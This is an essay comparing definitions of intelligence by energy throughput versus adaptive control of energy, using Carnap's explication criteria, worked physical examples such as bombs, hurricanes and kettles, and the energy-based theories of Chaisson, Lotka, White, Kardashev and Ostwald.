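# Should intelligence be defined by how much energy a system uses or by how well it controls energy?

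## The two definitions and what a good definition has to do

Most tests of intelligence, for people and machines, measure performance on tasks. A smaller body of work treats intelligence as a physical phenomenon. Everything that acts, whether a bacterium, a chess computer or a government, uses energy to do so, which suggests that energy could provide a common scale for comparing intelligence. Chen, Cambria and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence is Physical*, argue that intelligence emerges from interactions of energy, matter and information. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) offers an account that should hold whatever a system is made of.

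Intelligence can be defined by throughput, which is how much energy a system captures, commands or uses, or by control, which is how well it uses information to direct energy towards a goal. Throughput is easy to measure, but defining intelligence by it gives wrong results in obvious cases. The control definition seems right, but no instrument can measure control directly.

### The control definition

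In March 2026 a first-time contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, stated the control definition in one line: "Intelligence is adaptive control of energy through information." The contributor wanted a definition broader than one that requires abstract reasoning, which leaves out plants, bacteria and institutions, but narrower than one that accepts any successful optimisation, which lets in evolution and perhaps rivers. One line is too short to specify where between these the limit falls, so the contributor added a longer version with six conditions.

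The system must use information and feedback, meaning it registers something about its surroundings and acts differently as a result. A battery doesn't meet this condition because it stores energy but registers nothing that could change where the energy goes. A plant meets it because it opens and closes the pores in its leaves depending on how short of water it is.

The definition also includes what the system does with energy, which is to "capture, store, allocate, and recruit" it. A squirrel stores nuts, an ant colony moves workers between jobs, and people burn coal, which their bodies can't digest. The same clause covers "other resources", such as money, labour and other people's attention. Including these makes it doubtful whether the definition is still about controlling energy or about controlling resources in general, with energy as one of them.

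The definition requires the energy to go into "goal-relevant work". This is the only clause that might exclude rivers. A river moves a great deal of soil and reaches the sea, but we can explain this without assuming that it has a goal. However, the definition includes no way to identify a system's goal, and a generous observer can attribute one to almost anything.

Meanwhile the system must maintain either itself or its goals. A honeybee that dies stinging an intruder meets this condition because it has defended the hive, even though it has not maintained itself.

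The system should also preserve or expand its future options, which the contributor considers the deepest part of the definition. A fire consumes the fuel it depends on, whereas a beaver works to build a dam that gives it better access to food. Finally, the system has to do all of this as conditions change, so a wind-up toy that crosses a bare floor perfectly but gets stuck on the first rug scores low.

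On this account, intelligence comes in degrees. The contributor sketches a scale from a rock to a civilisation, distinguishes intrinsic intelligence from effective intelligence and autonomy, and concedes that no single number covers everything.

### The throughput definition

The contributor raises the throughput definition in the same post only as a misreading to prevent. An imagined critic asks whether defining intelligence as control of energy means that humans are intelligent just because they use a lot of it. The contributor answers that this confuses power with intelligence, and gives a bomb and a mathematician as the counterexample. Nobody in the post defends the throughput view, and it would be unfair to attribute it to anyone.

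The energy-use definition is still a useful point of comparison because it has a unit, the watt, and can rank any two systems without agreement on what their goals are. A control definition that cannot do the same is more plausible but less useful for comparing systems.

The contributor also expects that over long periods intelligence usually shows in the ability to secure and direct more resources. If that is right, high throughput would be evidence of intelligence, as a fever is evidence of infection, but it would not be what intelligence consists of.

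### Energy, information and the terms around them

Some words in these definitions have exact meanings in physics or information theory. Others, such as "goal", "option" and "adaptive", have either no exact meaning so far or several.

Energy, measured in joules, is what a system has to give up to heat, move or change something. Bringing a litre of water from 20°C to the boil takes about 335,000 joules. Power is energy per unit of time, and one watt is one joule per second. A 2,000-watt kettle delivers the energy to boil that litre in a little under three minutes, and a 1,000-watt kettle takes twice as long. Energy throughput is the energy passing through a system per unit of time, so it is a power. Work is energy that goes into moving something against a force. Someone who carries a 10-kilogram bag up a 3-metre flight of stairs does about 300 joules of work on the bag.

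A hot bath shows why the total amount of energy can mislead. In a room at 20°C, 150 litres of water at 40°C hold about 12.6 million joules more heat than they would at room temperature. An ideal engine running between the bath and the room could turn only about 0.4 million of those joules (3 per cent) into work. That part is the bath's free energy, given by *mc*[(*T* − *T*₀) − *T*₀ ln(*T*/*T*₀)], where *m* is the mass of the water, *c* its heat capacity (4,186 joules per kilogram per degree), and *T* and *T*₀ the temperatures of the bath and the room in kelvin. Once the bath has cooled to 20°C, its free energy is zero, although the water still contains plenty of heat.

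Dissipation is the loss of free energy as heat that can no longer do work. When a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 80 kilograms brake to a stop from 18 kilometres an hour, about 1,000 joules of kinetic energy become heat in the brake pads and air, where the energy still exists but can no longer move the bicycle.

A bit is the information that settles one choice between two equally likely options, such as the result of a fair coin toss. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities that can be told apart, so twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Physicists often use nats, which are based on natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Feedback means measuring the state of something and using the result to adjust the next action. A person who feels the shower and turns the tap is using feedback, but a toaster on a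 timer isn't, because it heats for the same time however brown the bread gets.

Two further terms need defining. The boundary determines which parts and energy flows count as belonging to the system. Suppose a refrigerator draws 50 watts and pumps 100 watts of heat out of its interior. It is a cooler if the boundary is around the interior, but a 50-watt heater if the boundary is around the whole kitchen. Any figure for intelligence per joule also depends on the boundary, which is presumably why *Bits per Joule*, a LessWrong summary of a paper on the thermodynamic limits of intelligence, states its measures of learning and control under explicit accounting conventions. The baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing. For example, if a cold would clear up in a week without treatment, a remedy has had no effect if the cold still takes a week to clear up.

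### Carnap's four tests

The standard account of how to replace a vague concept with an exact one comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, chiefly in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called this procedure explication. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes its two steps. The first is to clarify informally, with clear examples and counterexamples, which use of the old word is at issue. The second is to introduce the new concept, with explicit rules for applying it. Carnap judged the new concept by its similarity to the old one, its exactness, its fruitfulness and its simplicity, all of which are matters of degree.

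Under Carnap's similarity requirement, the new concept should work in most cases where people used the old one, but it can differ considerably. In his example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of "fish" with something like "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate", which excludes whales. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a more recent example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets.

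In *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) explain that a new concept can include things the old one excluded, or exclude things it included. Defining intelligence by energy use risks both, since it could count wildfires as intelligent and rank a frugal scholar lower. But one odd result is not enough to reject a definition. Excluding whales from the category of fish also seemed odd. We have to ask whether the definition is useful enough to justify such results.

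A concept can be made exact in stages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Methodology* gives Carnap's example of moving from "warm" to "warmer than" to a temperature of 25 degrees. Ranking real systems by how well they control energy requires at least the middle stage, a rule for deciding when one system controls energy better than another. The six conditions of the LessWrong definition are mostly still at the first stage. Throughput is at the last stage, because it can be expressed as a number once someone has drawn a boundary around the system. An exact concept doesn't need formulas, though. Brun points out that the zoologists' concept of fish has none.

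Carnap seems to have cared most about fruitfulness, by which he meant how many general laws a concept helps people state. Simply counting laws doesn't work, because trivial rewording can multiply them without end, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he left this problem open. An older LessWrong dispute involved a more everyday version of the test. In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu complained that people offer "intelligence" as an explanation when "magic" would fit the same sentences equally well. A commenter replied that saying a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start and lazy rivals, and saying a general won because he was intelligent likewise rules out a larger army and better luck.

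That reply sets a demanding standard for any energy-based definition of intelligence. More troops and guns roughly mean more energy, so a throughput definition cannot distinguish a clever general from a well-supplied one, which is the distinction people use the word "intelligence" to make. A control definition also has to account for luck. Another commenter observed that one in sixteen equally competent generals will win four even battles in a row by chance, so four victories are only four bits of surprise against a baseline of pure luck.

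Simplicity only breaks ties. The throughput definition is shorter than the control definition, which has six conditions, but that counts in its favor only if it does as well on the other tests.

The tests also conflict with each other. Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that we learn something from a new concept only where it differs from the old one, so some of the differences that make it less similar are needed to make it fruitful. The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson made a related objection in 1963, that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words and disappear when the vagueness does.

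Strawson looks right if intelligence is redefined as energy use. People who argue over whether a raven or a language model is intelligent are not confused about how much food or electricity it uses. Carnap's reply is more likely to work if intelligence is redefined as control of energy, because much of that argument may well come from people using one word for different things. A word can also be replaced by more than one concept. Carnap split "confirmation" into two: evidence that makes a hypothesis probable, and evidence that makes it more probable than before. The split removed a paradox in which every hypothesis seemed to confirm every other, because some of the paradox's premises held for one concept and some for the other.

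### Control without energy

Some control-type definitions don't mention energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, define intelligence by the work it does, much as one might define an engine as something that turns other forms of energy into motion, whatever its parts. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they divide that work into prediction (anticipating what one will observe) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome).

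Predictions can be scored objectively by the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. Scoring by the probability itself rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky, an honest forecast averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.64, which leaves out the second product), while a false claim of certainty averages 0.8. Under the logarithmic rule, measured in bits, the honest forecast averages −0.72, a forecast of 99 per cent averages −1.34, and a claim of certainty risks an infinite loss. Logarithmic scores also add up, so the total is the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground count as one question or two.

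Steering has no such universal score, because systems can steer towards different outcomes. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled while aiming at opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it says that anything that pursues outcomes without waste behaves as if it had probabilities and a utility function, which is a rule for trading outcomes off against each other. The theorem allows any utility function. Skill can be compared once the goal is fixed. For example, the chess program Stockfish steers a board towards checkmate better than any human does. The phrase "goal-relevant" in the LessWrong definition also implicitly depends on which goal is chosen.

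None of this refers to energy use. Stockfish needs electricity, but we don't judge its chess by how much it uses. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens, in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, likewise understand intelligent behaviour as adaptive control that works by minimising uncertainty. Their account includes energy as something that accurate prediction helps an organism conserve.

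A dissenting LessWrong post, *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, suggests that it may be wrong from the start to describe an agent purely in terms of information. Humans take in energy as food and apply force with their muscles, so they exchange energy as well as information with the world. This is true of animals generally and is a good reason to describe bodies in terms of energy, but it is a weaker reason to measure how well a system steers in those terms, because the chess engine Stockfish has no muscles and only has to output its next move.

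## The bomb and the mathematician

The simplest test of the throughput definition is to find something that uses a lot of energy and plainly has no intelligence. The LessWrong contributor chose a bomb, claiming without figures that it releases more energy in a second than a mathematician uses in a week. This claim is easy to check. "Bomb" here means only the explosive charge, not the person or mechanism that sets it off.

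### How large the bomb has to be

An adult sitting at a desk runs on about 100 watts, so the mathematician's body uses about 60 million joules in a week. That equals the energy in about 14.5 kilograms of TNT, at the conventional 4.184 million joules per kilogram. Her brain alone, at 20 watts, uses about 12 million joules, or 2.9 kilograms of TNT. The claim therefore holds for any bomb with more than 14.5 kilograms of TNT. A 500-pound aircraft bomb far exceeds this, with around 90 kilograms of explosive. A hand grenade with 200 grams has only enough energy to run her body for a little over two hours.

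The amount of TNT that matches the mathematician's energy use over a week depends on which energy is counted. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, the astrophysicist Chaisson (2014) puts the average adult's energy use at 130 watts, which raises the amount to about 19 kilograms. He puts the average US citizen's use at 12,500 watts when fuel and electricity are counted as well as food. Her week then equals 1.8 tonnes of TNT, which is more than the aircraft bomb releases. This doesn't help the throughput definition much, because a bigger bomb would still rank above her. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, enough to run her body at 100 watts for about 20,000 years.

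A bomb is remarkable for how fast it releases energy. Two kilograms of butter contain as much energy as 14.5 kilograms of TNT. But a detonation travels through TNT at roughly 7 kilometres a second, so it takes about 20 microseconds to get from the centre of a 14.5-kilogram ball to its surface. During that time, the power is around 3 trillion watts.

### What the example refutes

While it explodes, the bomb has a far higher energy throughput than the mathematician, but it is not more intelligent. So high throughput is not sufficient for intelligence, and the throughput definition as it stands is false.

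A determined defender could accept this odd result, as zoologists did with the whale, but would gain nothing by calling the bomb more intelligent than the mathematician. Physicists already use the word "power" to describe what follows from a high throughput, such as how much fuel a thing needs or how hot its surroundings get.

Like the bomb, common events such as wildfires release energy at a high rate. Dry wood gives off about 18 million joules per kilogram when it burns. A wildfire with a front one kilometre long, advancing six metres a minute and burning a kilogram of wood on every square metre, consumes 100 kilograms of wood a second. That releases 1.8 billion watts, as much as 18 million people use sitting at their desks.

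A hurricane is larger still, though how much larger depends on which energy one counts. The meteorologist Landsea calculates in *How much energy does a hurricane release?* that water vapour condensing in an average hurricane gives off 6.0 × 10¹⁴ watts of heat, based on rainfall of 1.5 centimetres a day over a circle 665 kilometres in radius. This is about 30 times the power that Chaisson gives for all of human civilisation. Keeping the winds going takes only 1.5 × 10¹² watts, or 1/400 of the heat from condensation.

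Emanuel, in *The power of a hurricane*, considers the wind figure more meaningful because most of the heat from condensation goes into lifting air. He points out that damp, stable air flowing over a mountain also releases a lot of heat, even though pushing it up takes work. He estimates the power of the winds at 3 × 10¹² watts for an average Atlantic hurricane and ten times as much for an extreme Pacific typhoon. Even Landsea's lower figure is nearly twice what the bodies of eight billion people use. But two reasonable answers for one storm differ by a factor of several hundred, which casts doubt on the throughput definition's main attraction, its exactness. To get a figure in watts, someone has to decide which flow of energy to measure as well as where to draw the boundary.

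The mathematician is evidence that a system can be more intelligent while using less energy. A throughput theorist might reply that bombs and storms don't belong on the scale because they have no intelligence, and that among things with some intelligence, more energy still means more intelligence. The LessWrong contributor has two cases that answer this reply. One is a child, who is intelligent long before she controls a power grid. Suppose she grows up to run a one-gigawatt power station. On the day she gets the job, she starts to control ten million times as much energy as her body uses, but she is no more intelligent than she was the day before.

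The contributor's other case is a poor but inventive society. By Chaisson's rough estimates, people in the farming societies of Euclid's time used about a tenth as much energy per head as Americans do now, but that doesn't suggest Euclid was less intelligent. Intelligence therefore doesn't require high energy throughput, though it requires some, because nothing can think or act without energy.

### Sustained power and captured energy

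A throughput theorist can still try to repair the definition by averaging power over a longer period, since the bomb's power exceeds the mathematician's only for an instant. Over a 70-year life, her body uses about 220 billion joules, equivalent to 53 tonnes of TNT. That is more than any conventional bomb holds, so averaging over those 70 years ranks her above all of them. But the Hiroshima bomb still averages about 28,000 watts, far above her 100.

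Averaging also doesn't exclude systems that release energy for a long time, such as wildfires and hurricanes, which last for days or weeks. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts and has been shining for roughly five billion years, so by this version of the definition it is more intelligent than anything on Earth.

The theorist could count only the energy that a system captures. A bomb captures none, because its makers put in all its energy, whereas the mathematician gets food. This definition excludes every bomb, including nuclear ones, but not the hurricane. Landsea describes a hurricane as roughly a heat engine, which takes in heat from the warm, humid air over a tropical ocean and releases cold exhaust about 12 kilometres up.

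A black roof of 100 square metres captures energy too, up to 20,000 watts if sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night. The theorist could exclude the roof by counting only free energy, which is energy that can do work, because warm tar holds very little of it. But a hectare of wheat does store free energy, and it receives about 2 million watts of sunlight on the same average. If it turns 0.1 per cent of this into plant matter, Chaisson's general figure for plants, it captures 2,000 watts, twenty times the mathematician's intake. To rank her above the wheat, the theorist would have to ask what each does with the energy, and intelligence would no longer be defined by throughput.

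### Energy per kilogram

Hurricanes, wheat fields and the Sun score high because of their size, so a better fix might be to divide by mass. Eric Chaisson has long used the resulting measure, which he calls energy rate density. It is the energy that passes through a system per unit of time and per unit of mass. Chaisson (2011) explains in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver* that energy flow alone would not be a good measure of complexity, because stars and galaxies handle vastly more energy than anything alive on Earth, yet life is probably more complex than either.

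He works in ergs per second per gram, and 10,000 of those make one watt per kilogram. Converted, some of the values in his 2011 and 2014 papers are:

| System | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants, generally | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 |
| Animals, generally | 4 |
| Human brain | 15 |
| Human society | 50 |
| Car | 100 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 2,700 |

Much of this fits the throughput view. The brain has a higher power per kilogram than the body, animals have a higher one than plants, and plants have a higher one than the Sun. The hurricane also no longer ranks near the top. The air over each square metre of the Earth's surface weighs about ten tonnes, so all the air over Landsea's circle weighs some 1.4 × 10¹⁶ kilograms, and the storm uses only about 0.04 watts per kilogram.

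The result, however, depends heavily on which mass is counted. Chaisson divides society's energy use by the mass of its people alone, leaving out buildings, roads and vehicles. If each person's share of those weighed ten tonnes, including it would lower society's figure from 50 watts per kilogram to about 0.25, well below the figure for a human body.

Kitchen appliances are a worse problem. A 2,000-watt kettle that weighs one kilogram has an energy rate density of 2,000 watts per kilogram. A brain that uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms has about 14 watts per kilogram (Chaisson takes a slightly lighter brain and gets 15), so the kettle scores about 140 times higher. Counting a litre of water as part of the kettle halves its score, which is still about 70 times the brain's. Even averaged over a day, a kettle that runs for three minutes ten times uses about 42 watts per kilogram, not counting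 the water, which is three times the brain's figure.

The body contains counterexamples too. In Chaisson's breakdown of the body's 130 watts, the heart uses 15 and the kidneys use 8. A heart weighs about 300 grams, and so does a pair of kidneys, so they use roughly 50 and 27 watts per kilogram. If energy use per kilogram defined intelligence, both would be more intelligent than the brain.

Comparing brains only with other brains gives more sensible results, but the differences are small. Chaisson's figures are about 5 watts per kilogram for a lizard's brain, 10 for a mouse's and 15 for an adult human's, with infants several times higher than adults. The adult human figure is three times the lizard's. His figures for physical activities vary more, from 3 watts per kilogram of body mass for a person fishing to 20 for a person cycling, nearly seven times as much.

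A mouse is a counterexample to the definition even with all three repairs. It keeps up its power for as long as it lives, finds its own food, and uses about 4 watts per kilogram, twice as much as a human. Under the repaired definition, it is therefore more intelligent than the mathematician. Comparing only their brains would put the mathematician ahead by a factor of 1.5, but the reason to single out brains is that they process information, which a definition based on throughput doesn't take into account.

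### What Chaisson was measuring

Most of these results don't count against Chaisson, who offers energy rate density as a measure of complexity, meaning roughly how intricate and varied a system's interacting parts are. He suggests in passing that the energy rate density of brains might be a better sign of intelligence than the ratio of brain mass to body mass, if the data existed. But he denies that a high value makes machines smarter than people, and says he makes no claim connecting the measure to "raw intelligence". *Energy Budgets of Evolving Nations and Their Growing Cities* (Chaisson, 2022) still uses it as a measure of complexity, this time of countries and cities.

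Chaisson treats machines the same way as stars and animals. Some historians had objected that the complexity of things people build is different in kind, but he replies that people and their machines are both part of nature. He therefore accepts that a jet aircraft may well be a hundred times more complex than a thinking mammal, and he sees no reason why a vacuum cleaner or a lawn mower should count as less complex than a living thing. (His figure for the 747 looks too high. The 110 million watts and 180 tons he gives for it come to about 610 watts per kilogram, which is still some forty times the brain's figure.) He does count pencils, mousetraps and can openers as simple because, he says, they are not sustained systems.

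The kettle is still a problem for Chaisson. He holds that each kind of system has an optimum range of energy flow, below which it cannot sustain itself and above which it is destroyed. This would exclude the bomb, which destroys itself, but not the kettle, which works within its range for years. He also expects outliers in any large set of data, but kettles are hardly outliers. Toasters, irons and hairdryers also have very high values because they are designed to produce heat.

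The physician Solis (2023), in *Reexamining "Free Energy Rate Density" as a Complexity Metric*, argues that Chaisson's approach counts too many things as complex. He lists seven common marks of a complex system, among them self-organisation and unpredictable behaviour, and proposes that a system should have at least five to count as complex. Cars, aircraft and computer chips have many interacting parts but, in his view, none of the other marks. Solis calculates that Chaisson's approach correctly excludes only one in five of the things that are not complex. This figure means little because it rests on just five cases, but it is hard to see how a car organises itself.

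Two of Solis's other objections also apply to using the measure for intelligence. He points out that Chaisson often reports the total energy passing through a system, including the energy it wastes, so a more efficient system can look simpler than it is. If the measure defined intelligence, halving the power a chip needs to do the same calculations would make it half as intelligent.

Solis also objects that the argument for energy rate density is circular, because Chaisson never checks it against any other measure of complexity. To avoid the same circularity, a throughput theorist would need an independent way to tell which systems are intelligent. The only one available so far is ordinary judgement, which rates the mathematician as more intelligent than the kettle.

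### What the example leaves open

The bomb is a good argument against the throughput definition but a poor one for the control definition, because almost any definition of intelligence ranks a mathematician above a bomb. Yudkowsky and Soares's account gives this ranking without mentioning energy, because it defines intelligence in terms of prediction and steering, and a bomb can't predict or steer. An IQ test or a spelling test would also rank the mathematician higher. To support the control definition, we would need a case where it ranks two systems differently from rival definitions and its ranking seems right.

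The mathematician is an awkward example for someone who wants to keep energy in the definition. Suppose she proves a theorem this week and an equally hard-working colleague fails to. Each brain takes in about 12 million joules over the week, and nearly all of it leaves as heat. Effort makes little difference to how much energy a brain uses. Chaisson notes that blood flow in an idle brain is at most 10 per cent lower than in a brain busy with a task. If energy use is proportional to blood flow, a week of daydreaming would reduce her brain's energy use by at most 1.2 million joules, the energy of about 300 grams of TNT.

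The mathematician and her colleague wrote different symbols, but a valid proof takes no more energy to write than an invalid one of the same length. A defender of the control definition has to explain in what sense she directed her energy better than her colleague, and measuring the energy alone can't show this.

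## Civilisations ranked by the energy they use

The throughput definition looks stronger when it ranks species and societies over thousands of years than when it ranks brief events such as bombs and hurricanes. Human civilisation uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, roughly 25 times what eight billion human bodies use at 100 watts each, while other animals use little energy beyond what they get from food. This difference probably has something to do with intelligence.

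The best argument for defining intelligence by the amount of energy a system uses is that whoever directs energy well tends to end up with more of it. A farmer who sows at the right time harvests more grain, and can then feed an ox to plough a second field. If this happens often enough, a society's energy use reflects how well its people used the energy they had. The biophysicist Alfred Lotka made a similar argument about living things, and the anthropologist Leslie White made one about cultures. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked whole civilisations by their energy use. None of them set out to measure intelligence.

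### Lotka's argument from natural selection

Lotka's *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution* (1922) starts from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy. *What did Lotka really say?* points out that Lotka meant energy that can do work, so the heat in a warm tar roof would hardly count.

Lotka argues that natural selection favours organisms that are good at capturing available energy and directing it towards the survival of their species. This may only change which organisms get the energy. Suppose two grasses cover a meadow so thickly that no light reaches the soil. If one grows taller and shades the other, it gains the light its rival loses, and the meadow as a whole captures the same amount. But selection also favours a grass that can root on a nearby bare slope where neither of these can grow. That grass captures sunlight no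 plant was using, so the total rises. Lotka concludes that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through the living world as long as unused energy and matter remain.

The energy flow can rise because there is more living matter or because the same amount turns over faster. Lotka illustrates faster turnover with American agriculture. The country's food crop came to 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories a year, or about 18 billion watts, enough to feed 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the fields would hold no more plants at any one time, but they would feed twice as many people, and the flow would double to 36 billion watts.

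Lotka was more careful about his principle than some of his admirers. Bettencourt, in *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, describes it as equating evolutionary fitness with the ability to obtain energy from the environment, and says it must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. But those laws don't guarantee a supply of unused energy. Lotka said that where the supply is limited, the advantage goes to the organism that uses its energy most economically. He also warned that selection can only act on the organisms that happen to arise. He thought some that could increase the flow of energy would probably turn up sooner or later, because so many kinds of organism are possible, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

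Later biology gives more reason for caution. According to *Power and Efficiency in Living Systems*, living things do not always maximise power at the expense of efficiency, and many organisms spend much of their time doing nothing. A python that lies still for a week after a meal, for example, is behaving normally.

Where Lotka's principle holds, it explains fitness. Van Valen's *Energy and Evolution* defines fitness entirely in terms of energy, and proposes as a law that natural selection maximises the energy organisms use for growth and reproduction. But an organism can be fit without being intelligent. The world's plants store energy at a rate of roughly 10¹⁴ watts, several times the rate at which humanity uses it, and people don't conclude from this that plants are intelligent.

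Lotka argues that when organisms direct energy well, the flow of energy grows, but only if there is energy to spare. On this argument, a large flow may result from good control.

### White's law of culture

White stated in his 1943 law of cultural development that culture develops as people harness more energy per head per year, or as their tools put that energy to work more efficiently, or both. He expressed this as the product *E* × *T*, where *E* is the energy per head and *T* is the efficiency of the tools. For example, someone chopping wood can get more done by working harder or by using a sharper axe.

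White's law therefore takes into account both how much energy a society uses and how efficiently it uses it. Suppose one society uses 2,000 watts per head and gets useful work from 10 per cent of it, while another uses 1,000 watts per head and gets useful work from 30 per cent. The first uses more energy, but the second ranks higher under White's law because it gets 300 watts of useful work per head, compared with 200 for the first.

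In *The Science of Culture* (1949), however, White calls energy "the primary and basic" factor and tools merely the means that serve it (quoted in Freitas, *Xenology*, 1979). He reasons that more energy leads to better tools. This is sometimes true, but better tools also lead to more energy. For example, coal-burning steam engines pumped water out of mines, which let miners reach deeper coal. White also writes that energy is enough to describe everything in the universe, from galaxies to a society of ants. If so, a description in terms of energy doesn't identify what is special about societies, let alone intelligent ones.

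White wanted to measure how far a culture had developed. LibreTexts' *Cultural Evolution Revisited* explains that he saw harnessing and controlling energy as the main function of culture, and the one that determines how advanced it is. He treated people's biological abilities as constant through history and attributed differences between societies to culture, so on his view a coal-burning society need not contain cleverer people than a wood-burning one.

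Even as a law of culture, White's law has trouble explaining the shift to farming, one of the largest changes in history. The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who had studied under White, objected that the first farmers harnessed no more energy per head than the hunters before them, because their main source of mechanical energy was still the human body. The total energy harnessed did rise, because farming fed more people, but if White had used that measure, a society could have advanced through population growth alone.

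The ecologist Howard Odum took energy as seriously as White did but came closer to the control definition. *Culture and Energy Usage* reports that Odum saw the gross amount of energy a society harnesses as only a starting point, and thought what mattered was whether the society has sensitive feedback loops that channel the energy into useful work. A city with such a loop burns less heating oil on mild days, so it uses less in total than a city without one that burns the same amount all winter.

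### Kardashev's scale

In 1964 Kardashev asked how much information a distant civilisation could send us by radio, which depends on how much power it can put into a transmitter. He sorted civilisations into three types by their energy use. A Type I civilisation uses about as much as humanity did at the time, about 4 × 10¹² watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and Type III the output of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Energy use is the right measure for this purpose, because a civilisation with a huge transmitter would be easier to detect than a more intelligent one that didn't transmit.

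The American astronomer Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale in 1973. His formula is

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

where *P* is the power a civilisation uses in watts. It moves Type I up to 10¹⁶ watts and puts ten billion times as much power between each type and the next. For humanity *P* is about 2 × 10¹³, whose logarithm is 13.3. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives 0.73. To reach 1.0 we would have to use 500 times as much energy as we do now, which would take a little over 300 years at 2 per cent growth a year.

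The formula is not limited to civilisations, so it can also rank some of the systems from the section on the bomb. The entry for Euclid's time multiplies Chaisson's rough figure of 1,250 watts per head by a guess of 200 million people.

| System | Watts | Sagan's *K* |
|---|---|---|
| Adult at a desk | 100 | −0.40 |
| Large power station | 10⁹ | 0.30 |
| Humanity in Euclid's time | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 0.54 |
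| Humanity now | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Average hurricane, by heat released | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.88 |
| Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

The hurricane has a higher *K* than humanity, which would make no sense if *K* measured intelligence. The ranking seems more sensible among human societies, but the difference between Euclid's time and ours comes mostly from population. Humanity uses about 80 times as much energy as it did then because there are 40 times as many people, each using only about twice as much on average.

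Sagan seems to have thought that power alone was not enough to describe a civilisation, so he proposed adding a letter for the information it holds to the number for its energy use. The letter A stands for a million bits, and each further letter stands for ten times as many. He placed humanity at about H, or 10¹³ bits. The letter doesn't measure intelligence either, since a large store of random numbers would rank highly. But Sagan saw that two civilisations with the same power could differ in how much they knew.

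### Weber's criticism of Ostwald

The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had earlier tried to explain culture by energy. In a 1909 book, he argued that cultural work consists of obtaining more raw energy and turning more of it into useful forms. He called the useful fraction the "goodness proportion". In one of his examples, an oil lamp turns 2 per cent of its energy into light, while a gas lamp with a glowing mantle turns 10 per cent.

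The lamps show that Ostwald had accounted for efficiency, which a throughput definition leaves out. The oil lamp needs 50 watts to give one watt of light, and the gas lamp needs 10. A household that switches from oil to gas and changes nothing else uses 80 per cent less energy for the same light, so it ranks lower by throughput. White's product stays the same, because 50 × 0.02 and 10 × 0.10 both equal 1, while Ostwald's fraction rises from 0.02 to 0.10.

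The sociologist Max Weber reviewed the book the year it came out and called it "pitifully bad", though he admired Ostwald as a chemist. Several of the objections in *"Energetic" Theories of Culture* (Weber, 1909) would apply equally to a theory of intelligence.

One objection is that the theory risks being empty. If an "advanced" culture just means one that is advanced in its use of energy, it is a tautology that advanced cultures use energy better. The same problem arises if we define intelligence by energy use. The best argument for that definition is that intelligent societies use a lot of energy, but the definition makes this true automatically, so it can't count as evidence.

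Weber also points out that a cabinet maker may spend a great deal of energy making a beautiful table, but the table will give no more heat when burned than a lump of wood of the same size. Its form makes it a work of art, and form can't be measured in calories. The example of the mathematician and her colleague raises the same problem.

Measuring efficiency doesn't solve the problem. Weber points out that if we judged painters by results per unit of energy, the fastest painter would rank highest, and better factory-made paints would count as artistic progress. The control definition also can't equate directing energy well with using little of it, because a student who handed in a blank exam paper would then rank highly.

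Weber goes further in his attack on the Belgian industrialist Ernest Solvay, to whom Ostwald dedicated the book. Solvay had written formulas for how much of a person's energy is useful to society. Weber objects that "useful to society" is a value judgement, and that he and Solvay would fill in completely different numbers. He does not object that the quantities are hard to measure or that the formulas leave things out, since Solvay could always add more variables. Anyone who tries to measure "goal-relevant work" must also make a value judgement, because the choice of goal cannot be derived from a quantity of energy.

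Other parts of the review apply less well to intelligence. Weber insists that economists can do without physics, and he may be right, but this doesn't show that a physical account of intelligence is impossible. He also wrongly says that no generator can ever match the efficiency of human muscle. Muscles turn at most about a quarter of the energy they use into mechanical work, while modern gas-fired power stations turn about 60 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity. His wider point still holds, because factories adopted engines when the engines were less efficient than the workers. He correctly predicted that a device for turning sunlight into electricity could be far less efficient than a steam engine and still win in the market, as solar panels have done while typically converting about a fifth of the sunlight.

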